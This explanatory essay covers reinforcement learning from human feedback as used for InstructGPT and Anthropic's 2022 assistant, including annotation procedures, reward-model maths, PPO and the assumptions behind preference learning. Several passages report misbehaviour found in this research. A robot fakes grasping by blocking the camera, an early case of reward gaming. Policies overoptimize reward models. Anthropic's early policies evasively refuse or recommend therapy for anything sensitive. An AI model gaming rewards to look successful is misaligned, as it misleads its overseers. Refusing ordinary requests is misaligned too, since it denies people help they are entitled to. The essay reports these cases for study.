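# Reinforcement learning from human feedback as introduced with InstructGPT: its assumptions about human preferences and the evidence for them

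## From human comparisons to a reward: the idea and its three assumptions

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to score well on a reward learned from human judgments. For language models, the judgments are mostly comparisons. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers collect thousands of these choices, train a second network to predict them, and then adjust the language model so that the second network gives its answers high scores. The method took its present shape in 2022, when OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model that follows instructions, and Anthropic used it to train an assistant to be helpful and harmless. Laboratories still rely on it, although they now also use judgments made by language models. Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the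 balance between human and model judgments in the latest models is unknown.

### Predicting text and following instructions

A language model is first trained to predict text. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability based on all the tokens before it. During pretraining, engineers adjust the model on an enormous body of writing, much of it from the internet, so that it gives higher probability to the tokens people wrote. To produce text, a program draws a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats.

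Nothing in this procedure favors a useful answer over a useless one. Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on "The Alignment Problem"*, reported that GPT-3, when asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, might continue with similar requests, such as one to explain climate change to a six-year-old. This is a reasonable prediction, because the original request could easily appear in a list of similar ones. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, described the model in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) as guessing how the text would continue if it came from "a random webpage". Given the moon landing request, InstructGPT answered that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back to Earth. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, called the prediction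 objective "misaligned" because it differs from the objective of following the user's instructions helpfully and safely.

One remedy is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers to a set of prompts and engineers continue training the model to predict those answers. This teaches the model to respond to requests, but it is still learning to imitate. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, pointed out that the imitation objective does not separate an invented fact from a harmless choice of synonym, since both depart from what the human wrote. The objective also pulls the model toward poor demonstrations along with good ones. People also have to write every demonstration, and telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. Lambert gives this difference as a core intuition for why comparison data works.

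### Rewards that nobody could write down

Reinforcement learning can train a program on judgments of quality. The program acts, receives a number called a reward, and changes its behavior to get more reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. For a language model, the prompt is the situation, the answer is the action, and the model itself is the policy.

Most tasks, unlike video games, have no built-in score to use as a reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. The reward would have to be computed from the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear how. If a designer writes down a rough approximation, the robot often learns to satisfy the approximation but fails at the task. Demonstrations do not always help either, because a person cannot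 easily show a robot with many joints and a nonhuman body how to move. A person could watch the robot and give it rewards directly, but these systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for a person to watch.

Christiano and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, had paid annotators judge a small sample of the program's behavior and trained a network, called the reward model, to predict how they would judge the rest. The annotators watched pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and indicated which they preferred. They could also mark the clips as equally good or impossible to compare. The researchers asked for comparisons instead of numerical scores because people found it much easier to give them consistently. While the annotators worked, the program kept training on the reward model's current estimates, and the annotators received new clips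 of its behavior.

With 700 human comparisons, the program did nearly as well on eight simulated robotics tasks as ordinary reinforcement learning did with the true reward. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the program learned substantially on most of them, but it never got past the first level of Qbert. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a behavior with no ready-made reward, using about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. DeepMind (2017) presented the method as removing the need to specify a goal in advance.

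In most of these tests, the researchers could check the learned reward against a real one, a check that later work lacked. An Atari game, for example, has a score that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the play. Without such a check, an error can go unnoticed. *Learning from human preferences*, OpenAI's post about the same work, describes a robot that was trained to grasp objects. It learned to put its manipulator between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it, and the people watching rewarded it.

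### From choices to scores

A comparison yields a choice, while reinforcement learning needs a number. Christiano and colleagues bridged the gap with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical rule from 1952. It supposes that each answer has a score, $r$, and that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

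Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that people will prefer A with probability $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 1/1.37 \approx 0.73$, or about 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73% as scores of 2 and 1, so a single score means nothing by itself. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, explains that comparisons can determine only the differences between scores.

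Training uses the formula in reverse, to infer scores from choices. The reward model, usually a language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, scores both answers. Training then adjusts the model to make the annotator's actual choice more probable. If the model scored A one point above B and the annotator chose A, the correction is small; if the annotator chose B, it is about 2.7 times as large. Christiano and colleagues compared the method to Elo ratings in chess, where an upset likewise changes the two players' ratings more than an expected win does.

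Scores on this scale don't distinguish disagreement between people from inconsistency within each person. A lead of 1 fits a population in which 73% of people firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B, but it fits equally well if every person wavers and chooses A 73% of the time. Christiano and colleagues did allow for mistakes by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time, but they used the same rate for every person and every question.

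### The move to text

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to language at OpenAI, using GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. They began with style, asking annotators to read the opening of a book passage and pick the most cheerful of four possible continuations or, in a second task, the most vividly descriptive. People preferred the continuations of a model trained on about 5,000 such choices to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description.

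Training a policy on text required a restraint. A reward model gives sensible scores only to text resembling what it saw in training, and a policy chasing high scores will wander away from such text. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy for positive sentiment with no restraint, it produced strings like "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" They therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward:

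$$r_{\text{total}} = r(x,y) - \beta\,\bigl[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \rho(y \mid x)\bigr]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi(y|x)$ the probability that the policy gives that answer, and $\rho(y|x)$ the probability that the starting model gave it. The difference in brackets, averaged over the policy's own answers, is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the starting model's. It is zero when the two are identical. If an answer has become ten times as likely, the difference is about 2.3. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the value Ziegler and colleagues used for news articles, this lowers the answer's reward by 0.23 points.

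The training worked less well for summarization than for style. After 60,000 human labels, the models mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Annotators preferred these summaries to ones written by people for 84% of news articles and 96% of Reddit posts. The researchers concluded that what the annotators judged did not match the quality they had wanted the model to learn. The instructions told annotators to penalize inaccuracy but did not mention copying. Copied sentences are usually accurate and quick to spot, so annotators could work fast by checking for little besides copying.

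Stiennon and colleagues tried to fix this. They sent comparisons in large batches, trained annotators with detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and regularly told them how they were doing. Annotators came to agree with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, while the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on these comparisons to the human-written originals 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size that had only had supervised fine-tuning. However, Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary as one that they themselves judged good, so the annotators were standing in for the researchers. They acknowledged that this would probably be inappropriate for tasks on which people disagree about what the model should do.

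They also trained a range of policies against an early reward model, some lightly and some heavily, and asked annotators to judge the summaries. Light training made the summaries better. With more training, their quality fell while the predicted quality kept rising, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. Training against a reward model past the point where higher scores mean better answers is called overoptimization.

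### The three links

In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, and Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, at Anthropic, extended the method from summaries to nearly anything a user might type. Bai and colleagues expected human feedback to have its greatest advantage where an intuition is too complex to turn into a rule but "easy to elicit" from people. That expectation already contains two assumptions, that the intuitions are there and that asking brings them out. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, set out the whole chain:

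1. People have preferences about model outputs.
2. The annotation task elicits those preferences.
3. Reward models learn them from the resulting data.

The first link fails when the annotator has no view to report. Survey researchers call an answer given in that condition a non-attitude, and the sign of one is that the same person may well answer differently when asked again later. A constructed preference is an intermediate case, which a person forms while answering from whatever the question brings to mind. It is a real judgment, but a different wording might have produced another one. The second link fails when a person has a view but the recorded choice reflects something else, such as haste or an unusual reading of the instructions. The third link fails when the choices reflect the annotators' views but the reward model scores answers in a way those annotators would reject.

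An invented example shows that the failures can occur separately. A user writes that they have had headaches most days for three months and take ibuprofen nearly every day, and asks what to do. Answer A is long and kind and recommends sleep, water and less stress. Answer B gives better advice in three sentences. It explains that painkillers taken this often can themselves cause headaches, and it recommends seeing a doctor.

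Suppose an annotator who knows nothing about headaches compares the pair. They read both answers carefully and understand the question, but have no opinion about which advice is sounder. The form requires a choice, so they pick A, though a week later they would have picked B. They had no preference to report, yet the reward model can fit such choices as well as any others. If the choices are random, A and B will end up with similar scores. If they lean toward whatever stood out, perhaps the kind tone, the reward model will learn a preference for kindness over substance in medical advice that nobody held before being asked.

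Now suppose a nurse makes the same comparison, thinks B is better, and would think so again next month. The instructions ask for the "more helpful" answer, which the nurse takes to mean the friendlier and more thorough one, and so picks A. The nurse has a stable preference and the reward model learns exactly what the nurse recorded, but the recorded choice doesn't match the preference. Hiring more nurses with the same instructions would only reinforce the error. This reading of the task is plausible, since Bai and colleagues mostly let their annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit.

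Finally, suppose the nurse and all the nurse's colleagues pick B. In thousands of other comparisons the longer answer usually won, often because it was better, so the reward model has learned to treat length as a sign of quality and scores A, the longer answer, higher. Stiennon and colleagues measured a bias of this kind in their reward models. When an edit improved a summary by making it shorter, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model gave it the higher score only 62.6% of the time.

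More data or a bigger network may fix the last of these faults, but not the nurse's misreading, which calls for better instructions. But no instructions can get a medical opinion from someone who has none. The usual test of a reward model is whether it predicts choices that its developers held back from training. This test cannot detect the first two faults, because the held-back choices share them. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a model using the same group of annotators who had trained it, since a good result shows only that the model fits those people's judgments.

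Ghafouri and colleagues argue that researchers have neglected the early links in the chain, spending years on better ways to combine and learn from annotations and "almost no effort asking whether the responses we collect are preferences". They accept that many comparisons, particularly between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one, probably rest on stable preferences, but they worry about questions of value and harm. The early work did not ignore the second link, since Stiennon and colleagues took great trouble over their annotators. But they judged success by measuring agreement between different people, which doesn't show whether any of those people would have agreed with themselves a month later.

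## The two 2022 pipelines, step by step

Both 2022 projects followed the method that Stiennon and colleagues had used for summaries, but they collected the comparisons differently. OpenAI tested its annotators, gave them detailed instructions and had them rank answers to other people's requests. Anthropic had annotators chat with a model about whatever they liked and choose between two replies at every turn.

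### OpenAI's annotators and their instructions

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 annotators through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. In a screening test, candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked several answers to the same prompt, wrote responses to delicate requests, and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. The researchers also did the flagging and ranking themselves, and looked for candidates who agreed with them roughly 75% of the time or more. The team therefore consisted partly of people who already judged answers much as the researchers did.

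Most prompts came from customers trying out an earlier version of InstructGPT in the Playground, OpenAI's web page for experimenting with its models. Annotators wrote instructions to train that earlier version because few customers were writing them yet. Of the customer prompts, 46% asked for a piece of writing, such as a story or an advertisement. Another 12% were open questions, and 11% asked for ideas. More than 96% of the data was in English.

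The annotators were thus judging answers to somebody else's request. They had to infer what the user wanted and could skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that an annotator's reading might differ from what the user meant. Early in the project they also asked annotators whether each output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it took too much speculation about how someone would use the text. This bears on the first link, because the researchers themselves concluded that annotators did not know enough to answer that question usefully.

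The researchers also changed the criteria partway. They had annotators put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, "since this is what we really care about". The researchers had not yet worked out when a model should refuse a request, and they worried that a model trained to refuse would also turn down innocent ones.

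The evaluation instructions told annotators to normally favor the more truthful and harmless output. They could favor a much more helpful one if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the task was not in a high-stakes area such as medical or legal advice. In borderline cases, they were to choose the output they would rather receive from a customer assistant trying to help them. An annotator following the instructions for each stage could rank the same two answers one way for training and the opposite way for evaluation without changing their mind about either. A ranking is therefore a judgment under a particular set of rules, and it may or may not match the annotator's own preference.

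### From rankings to a reward model

The first dataset contained about 13,000 prompts with answers written by annotators. The researchers used it to fine-tune GPT-3 with supervised learning, which gave them a model that could already follow instructions fairly well. The second dataset contained about 33,000 prompts, each with four to nine model outputs for annotators to rank. The third contained about 31,000 customer prompts for reinforcement learning, with no human answers or rankings.

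Annotators first gave every output a quality score from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. Then they ranked the outputs. The researchers encouraged ties when two outputs seemed about equally good, but left the tied pairs out of training.

A ranking of $K$ outputs contains $\binom{K}{2} = K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four outputs yield 6 comparisons and nine yield 36. This produces many comparisons from one reading of the prompt, but they are not separate judgments. An annotator who ranks A above B and B above C has also ranked A above C, even if they would not have chosen A when shown only those two. A ranking therefore cannot record circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

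The overlap also caused a technical problem. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, meaning that it fitted its training examples too closely and did worse on new ones. Each output in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so the model was in effect seeing it eight times. They solved this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together. For one prompt, the quantity that Ouyang and colleagues trained the reward model to reduce, called the loss, is:

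$$L(\theta) = -\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{\text{pairs}}\log\sigma\bigl(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\bigr)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the reward model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The prompt is $x$, $y_w$ is the output that the annotator ranked higher, and $y_l$ is the one ranked lower. The reward model gives each output a score, $r_\theta$. As in the Bradley–Terry model, the logistic function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the scores into the predicted probability that an annotator would prefer $y_w$. The logarithm of this probability is zero when the probability is 1 and falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so the minus sign at the front makes the loss large when the model gives a low probability to the annotator's actual choice. The sum runs over all the pairs in the ranking, and training averages the result across prompts. Dividing by the number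 of pairs keeps a ranking of nine outputs from counting six times as much as a ranking of four.

If the reward model scores the preferred output one point higher than the other, the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it scores the preferred output one point lower, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. The formula does not include how much better the annotator thought the output was or who the annotator was.

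OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters for every policy, including the one with 175 billion. Larger reward models might predict the rankings better, but their training was less stable and reinforcement learning with them would have required much more compute. Only the differences between scores matter, so the researchers shifted the scale to give the annotators' demonstrations an average score of zero.

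### Reinforcement learning with PPO

Ouyang and colleagues trained the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2017. The policy receives a customer's prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores the answer, and the episode ends. Another network, the value function, starts as a copy of the reward model and estimates how much reward to expect. Training makes the answer's tokens more probable if the reward is higher than expected and less probable if it is lower.

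The "proximal" in PPO refers to keeping each update small. The policy writes a batch of 512 answers, and training then updates the policy several times using that batch. After each update, the answers are slightly less representative of what the policy would now write. PPO therefore compares each token's new probability with its probability when the policy wrote the answer. Once the ratio has moved by more than 20% in the direction training is pushing it, moving it further no longer improves the training objective. Over the whole run, the policy wrote 256,000 answers, about eight for each prompt.

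The full objective, which training tries to increase, has two parts:

$$E_{(x,y)\sim \pi}\left[r_\theta(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,E_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\bigl[\log\pi(x)\bigr]$$

The first is the reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model, $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$, which was fine-tuned on demonstrations. OpenAI applied the penalty to each token, with $\beta$ at 0.02. If the policy makes each token of a 100-token answer 10% more likely than $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$ does, the log ratios add up to about 9.5 and the penalty is about 0.19 points. Annotators gave poor ratings to policies trained with no penalty or with $\beta$ at 2, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02.

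The second part rewards the policy for predicting ordinary text from GPT-3's pretraining data. The researchers added it because training on the reward model's scores had damaged other abilities. On SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, the largest model scored 43.7 without worked examples, down from GPT-3's 64.3. Mixing in pretraining text raised the score to 59.9. Making the KL penalty 100 times stronger did not repair such losses in the smallest model.

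Mixing in pretraining text made little difference to which outputs annotators preferred. They compared answers to customers' requests, few of which involved answering a question about a supplied passage. A model could therefore get much worse at answering such questions without affecting the annotators' choices.

### What OpenAI's training achieved

Annotators preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, a model more than 100 times its size. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT over GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. This figure fell to 71% when the researchers began GPT-3's prompts with examples of how to follow instructions, so some of InstructGPT's advantage came from the lack of such examples. The test prompts came from customers whose requests the researchers had not used in training.

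InstructGPT also made things up less often. On tasks such as summarization, where the output should use only information from the supplied text, annotators found invented information in 21% of its outputs, against 41% of GPT-3's. When asked to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but without that request the advantage disappeared. When asked to be as biased and offensive as possible, it was more toxic than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues called its tendency to follow harmful instructions perhaps its greatest limitation. They had told annotators to prioritize helpfulness when labeling the training data, so this behavior was close to what they had asked annotators to reward.

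For the largest model, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together took less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3. Pretraining took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second sustained for a day. Supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 and reinforcement learning took 60. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' requests, alignment was a better use of resources than training larger models.

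InstructGPT still made simple mistakes. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories and attributed them to experts. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the relevant factors, including the weight of the cannonball. The researchers suspected that the model hedged partly because they had instructed annotators to reward "epistemic humility". If they were right, this would be a failure of the second link, because the annotators followed their instructions and the reward model was trained on their judgments, but the result was an answer few people would want.

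### Anthropic's open conversations

Bai and colleagues also hired annotators, mostly from Amazon's Mechanical Turk and the rest from Upwork. An annotator typed a message to a model with 52 billion parameters, read two replies, chose one and continued the conversation from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

With this design, annotators wrote the requests themselves, so they did not have to guess what a user meant. But they wrote them because it was their job. An annotator who asked how to introduce a new dog to the family cat might own neither animal, and would never find out whether the advice worked.

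Anthropic did not test whether annotators made good choices. The researchers read annotators' conversations and kept working with those who wrote in a sophisticated and varied way, because they thought such people would also judge replies well. They hoped that variety and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for the lack of closer checking, although early on roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data.

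The claim that annotators could interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit also needs some qualification. They had plenty of room for judgment, but they also received guidance. The helpfulness task linked to a page of worked examples, including a question about the cost of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta. The page described a reply quoting an exact fare as "terrible", because the model had no access to that information. It also included a warning against needless chatter and instructions to reward replies that were polite and modest about the model's knowledge. The researchers discussed difficult cases with regular annotators in a Slack channel.

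Annotators had instructions to check specific factual claims and to be very careful not to reward false ones, yet they often preferred replies containing web links that did not work. Bai and colleagues had not expected much fact-checking, but they noted that a dead link is about the easiest falsehood to catch. An annotator who had clicked the link might well have chosen the other reply, so the recorded choice probably reflects the annotator's effort more than a preference for false information.

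Bai and colleagues asked annotators to mark how strongly they preferred one reply to the other, and to use the middle of the scale when the two seemed equally good or bad. They then discarded every comparison with the weakest available preference and gave the rest equal weight, whether the preference was mild or strong. This probably removed many choices made without a real preference, at least where annotators admitted it, but it also removed the record of how often that happened.

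In all, Anthropic collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness, and used no human demonstrations. The researchers started with a model they had trained to behave, without a prompt, as it did when given a long prompt of exemplary conversations. They trained reward models of several sizes, up to 52 billion parameters, first on comparisons built from websites such as Stack Exchange and Reddit and then on the annotators' choices. For reinforcement learning they used PPO with about half a million prompts, most of them written by a language model. They set the KL penalty coefficient to 0.001 and thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

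Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic found that its larger models improved on most standard tests after this training, although the smaller ones got worse. Annotators preferred its helpful and harmless assistant's responses to those of professional writers 56% of the time. Bai and colleagues urged caution about that comparison because they considered many of the writers' prompts "softball questions".

### Choosing the more harmful reply

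Anthropic collected the harmlessness data separately. Annotators tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful, a practice called red teaming, and chose the more harmful of its two replies. The conversation continued from the chosen reply, so annotators could lead the model into increasingly harmful behavior. The researchers had at first asked people to provoke harm and then choose the least harmful reply, but this confused some of them and often led to errors in the data. *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic's follow-up paper, says more loosely that annotators labeled the response "more helpful or harmless", but in the original study they were instructed to choose the more harmful one.

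The new task was easier to understand. But once a conversation had taken a bad turn, annotators kept it going that way, and the model responses they compared rarely included a good answer to a harmful request. The reward model therefore learned what to avoid but very little about what to do instead, so a policy could score well just by refusing.

Early policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, for example recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers had wanted an assistant more like a "hostage negotiator", which would explain why a request is harmful and perhaps talk the person out of it. They reduced the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, and advised others to have annotators choose the better reply. One aim of *Constitutional AI* was to eliminate evasive responses.

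Bai and colleagues described the evasive policies as overoptimized for harmlessness and undertrained for helpfulness, which attributes part of the problem to training. The annotators may have judged every pair correctly, and the reward model may have learned their judgments well. But the annotators never had to describe a good answer to a dangerous question, and the researchers had no data from which to learn what one looks like.

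The two kinds of data also conflicted. A reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons predicted the harmlessness comparisons much worse than chance, and vice versa. Larger reward models trained on both were less affected by this conflict. They may have learned to recognize which kind of request they were scoring and apply the matching standard.

### Weekly retraining

As a policy improves, it starts to write replies better than any the reward model has seen, and the reward model's scores for those replies are less reliable. To address this, Anthropic's researchers had annotators compare replies from their newest policies. About once a week for five weeks, they added the new helpfulness comparisons to the old ones and trained new reward models and policies from scratch. They used several versions of the policy at once because reinforcement learning makes a policy's replies less varied.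 OpenAI's procedure allowed for similar rounds, but most of its comparisons came from models trained only with supervised fine-tuning.

To check that any benefit did not come simply from more data, Bai and colleagues trained two policies on equal numbers of comparisons, about 44,000 each. One set of comparisons came entirely from the earliest model, and the other came in equal parts from the earliest model, an intermediate stage and the weekly policies. Annotators clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

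The comparisons became harder to predict as the replies improved. The final reward model correctly predicted 74% of choices between the earliest replies, 70% between those from the intermediate stage and 67% between those from the weekly policies. Bai and colleagues took this to mean that good replies are harder to tell apart. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the reward model is worse at comparing good replies or annotators choose between them more arbitrarily.

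| | Ouyang and colleagues (OpenAI) | Bai and colleagues (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | About 40, screened partly for agreement with researchers | About 20 produced some 80% of the early data; chosen for their writing |
| Who wrote the requests | Mostly customers | The annotators themselves |
| The judgment | Rank 4 to 9 outputs | Choose one of two replies at each turn |
| Criteria | Detailed rules; helpfulness first in training | Largely the annotator's own, with worked examples |
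| Harm | No separate training data | Separate data; choose the more harmful reply |
| Weak or absent preferences | Ties dropped | Weakest preferences dropped |
| Starting policy | Fine-tuned on human demonstrations | Trained to imitate its own prompted behavior |
| Largest reward model used | 6 billion parameters | 52 billion parameters |
| KL coefficient | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Pretraining text mixed in | Yes | No |
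| New data during the project | Mostly from supervised models | Roughly weekly, from the latest policies |

### How far people agreed

OpenAI's training annotators agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. OpenAI also hired a second group from the same companies, without the screening test, and used none of its judgments for training. Members of this group agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, so that level of agreement evidently didn't require screening. This group also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training annotators did.

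At Anthropic, researchers and annotators agreed on only about 63% of a sample of some 320 comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Bai and colleagues called this agreement poor, though they suspected that the sample was unrepresentative. The 63% figure is not directly comparable with OpenAI's figures, which measure agreement among annotators and come from different prompts. Anthropic had also tried having annotators review one another's conversations, but found that agreement was a bad indicator of quality. People who raised harder topics got lower agreement scores because the replies to their questions were harder to judge.

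Anthropic's largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the annotators did, even though it had learned from the annotators. This may be because individual mistakes partly cancel out when a model learns from thousands of choices. That would be encouraging for the third link, but the difference was small.

OpenAI tested more directly whether its reward model had learned only the habits of particular people. The researchers divided the annotators into five groups, trained a reward model on four and had it predict the choices of the fifth, repeating this for each group. The reward models predicted 72.4% of choices by annotators they had trained on and 69.6% of choices by the held-out annotators. Most of what they had learned was therefore common to the whole team. But all the annotators had passed the same screening and followed the same instructions, so they would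 also share any misreading that the instructions encouraged.

### Whose preferences these are

Ouyang and colleagues stated explicitly that they had aligned InstructGPT with the choices of their annotators, not with human values in general. They wrote that those choices were shaped by the instructions, by the work being "a paid job", and by the people who had given the annotators the work. An annotator who wants to keep a job has a reason to choose the answer the employer seems to want. The researchers called for more study of how instructions and interfaces affect the labels. They had not varied either in a controlled way, so their results cannot show how large these effects were.

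The researchers wrote the annotators' instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room, so Ouyang and colleagues said that they were also aligning the model to their own preferences. Customers also influenced the model by supplying most of the prompts, and their interests could differ from those of the people using their products. For example, a company might want a chatbot that keeps people on its site for as long as possible. The customers were not typical of the public either, because for most of the project OpenAI admitted them from a waitlist that had begun with its own employees, which skewed the group toward the company's networks.

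The annotators were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three-quarters were under 35. To save money, the researchers had only one annotator label most comparisons, so they usually couldn't see where a second person would have disagreed. They questioned whether the average choice is the right target when people disagree, and suggested that the views of annotators from a minority group might deserve more weight for text that mainly affects that group.

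Anthropic's annotators came largely from the United States, and 19 of the 28 regular annotators who answered its survey were white. Bai and colleagues said they relied on annotators' common sense to test a technique and deliberately left open how a deployed assistant should behave, which they did not think researchers alone should decide. They raised the possibility that an independent organization with legal, ethical and cultural expertise could build a public dataset of comparisons.

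Bai and colleagues also pointed to a limit that a more representative group of annotators would not remove. Their model once gave a plausible history of the word "gaol" with small mistakes that most readers could find only by looking the word up. When errors are that subtle, annotators stop penalizing them, and training does not reward the policy for getting the facts right. The researchers therefore doubted that human feedback was the best way to make a model honest, or to train it for any goal on which human judgment is not the best source of information.

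## Theoretical arguments: what must be true for comparisons to yield a reward

Both 2022 projects used thousands of human choices to give each answer a single score. The Bradley–Terry model makes this possible, but it requires substantial assumptions about the people who made the choices. When those assumptions fail, a reward model can fit its data as well as any set of scores could and still misrepresent the annotators' preferences.

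### What a single score requires

Scores can represent people's judgments exactly only under five conditions:

- People can compare any two answers, and either prefer one or find them equally good.
- Their preferences are transitive, so that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- The choice between A and B does not depend on which other answers are on offer.
- All the judgments share one scale, whoever made them and whatever quality they had in mind.
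- Mistakes are random, and they become rarer as the gap between two answers grows, following the logistic curve.

The condition on mistakes requires more than a consistent order of answers. If people pick A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, A's score must be one point above B's, and B's one point above C's. A is then two points above C, so people should pick A over C 88% of the time. If they do so 99% of the time instead, no set of scores fits all three percentages, even though the order is clearly A, B, C.

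The first condition, completeness, can fail even for a thoughtful person who understands both options. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. Someone might find neither option better without finding them equal. If they were exactly equal, adding a hundred dollars to one would make it the better option, and for most people it wouldn't. Scores cannot represent this, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. An annotator who marks a tie could mean that two responses are equally good or that they are incomparable.

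In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert traces the single score to a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1947. If a person's preferences among gambles obey certain axioms, including completeness and transitivity, then a single utility function represents them, and the person acts as if maximizing its average. Lambert argues that essentially none of the axioms hold in RLHF, because preferences drift, depend on framing, can be circular when the options are complex, and have many dimensions. These problems differ in kind; drift, for instance, is a reason to distrust old comparisons, but a person whose tastes change could still have preferences that fit a score at any given moment.

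Annotators also never compare gambles. RLHF instead infers the difference in reward between two answers from how consistently people choose one over the other, which is not the same as how strongly they prefer it.

### What comparisons can identify

If all five conditions hold and developers have unlimited comparisons, they can recover the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt, but not across prompts, because people only compare answers to the same prompt. For example, adding 100 points to the score of every answer to a question about headaches would not change any predicted choice. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proved that it would not change the best policy either, since the policy chooses its answer but not its prompt. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) makes the general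 point that ambiguity is harmless when every reward compatible with the data leads to the same outcome. However, because scores are not comparable across prompts, a higher score on one prompt than on another is no evidence that the model handles the first prompt better.

The comparisons must also connect the answers. If annotators compare A only with B and C only with D, their choices contain no information about A against C, and the reward model can only estimate which is better from their resemblance to other answers. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, found that the amount of data learning requires depends on two things, this connectivity and the margin by which people prefer one answer to another.

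The scale of the scores depends on how consistent the annotators are. If people choose A over B 95% of the time, the fitted gap is about 3 points. If carelessness reduces this to 73%, the gap falls to about 1, even though the answers and people's opinions of them are the same. With smaller gaps, the same KL penalty keeps the policy closer to its starting point. Careless annotation can therefore weaken training even when it doesn't change the order of the answers.

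A deeper ambiguity is that annotators' choices alone cannot reveal their goals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that the same behavior fits both a person who pursues their goals and a person who has the opposite goals and consistently acts against them. The Bradley–Terry model rules out the second, implausible account by assuming that people pick the better answer more often than the worse one. This assumption is reasonable for most questions, but less so when a wrong answer is more persuasive.

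### A cycle that looks like indifference

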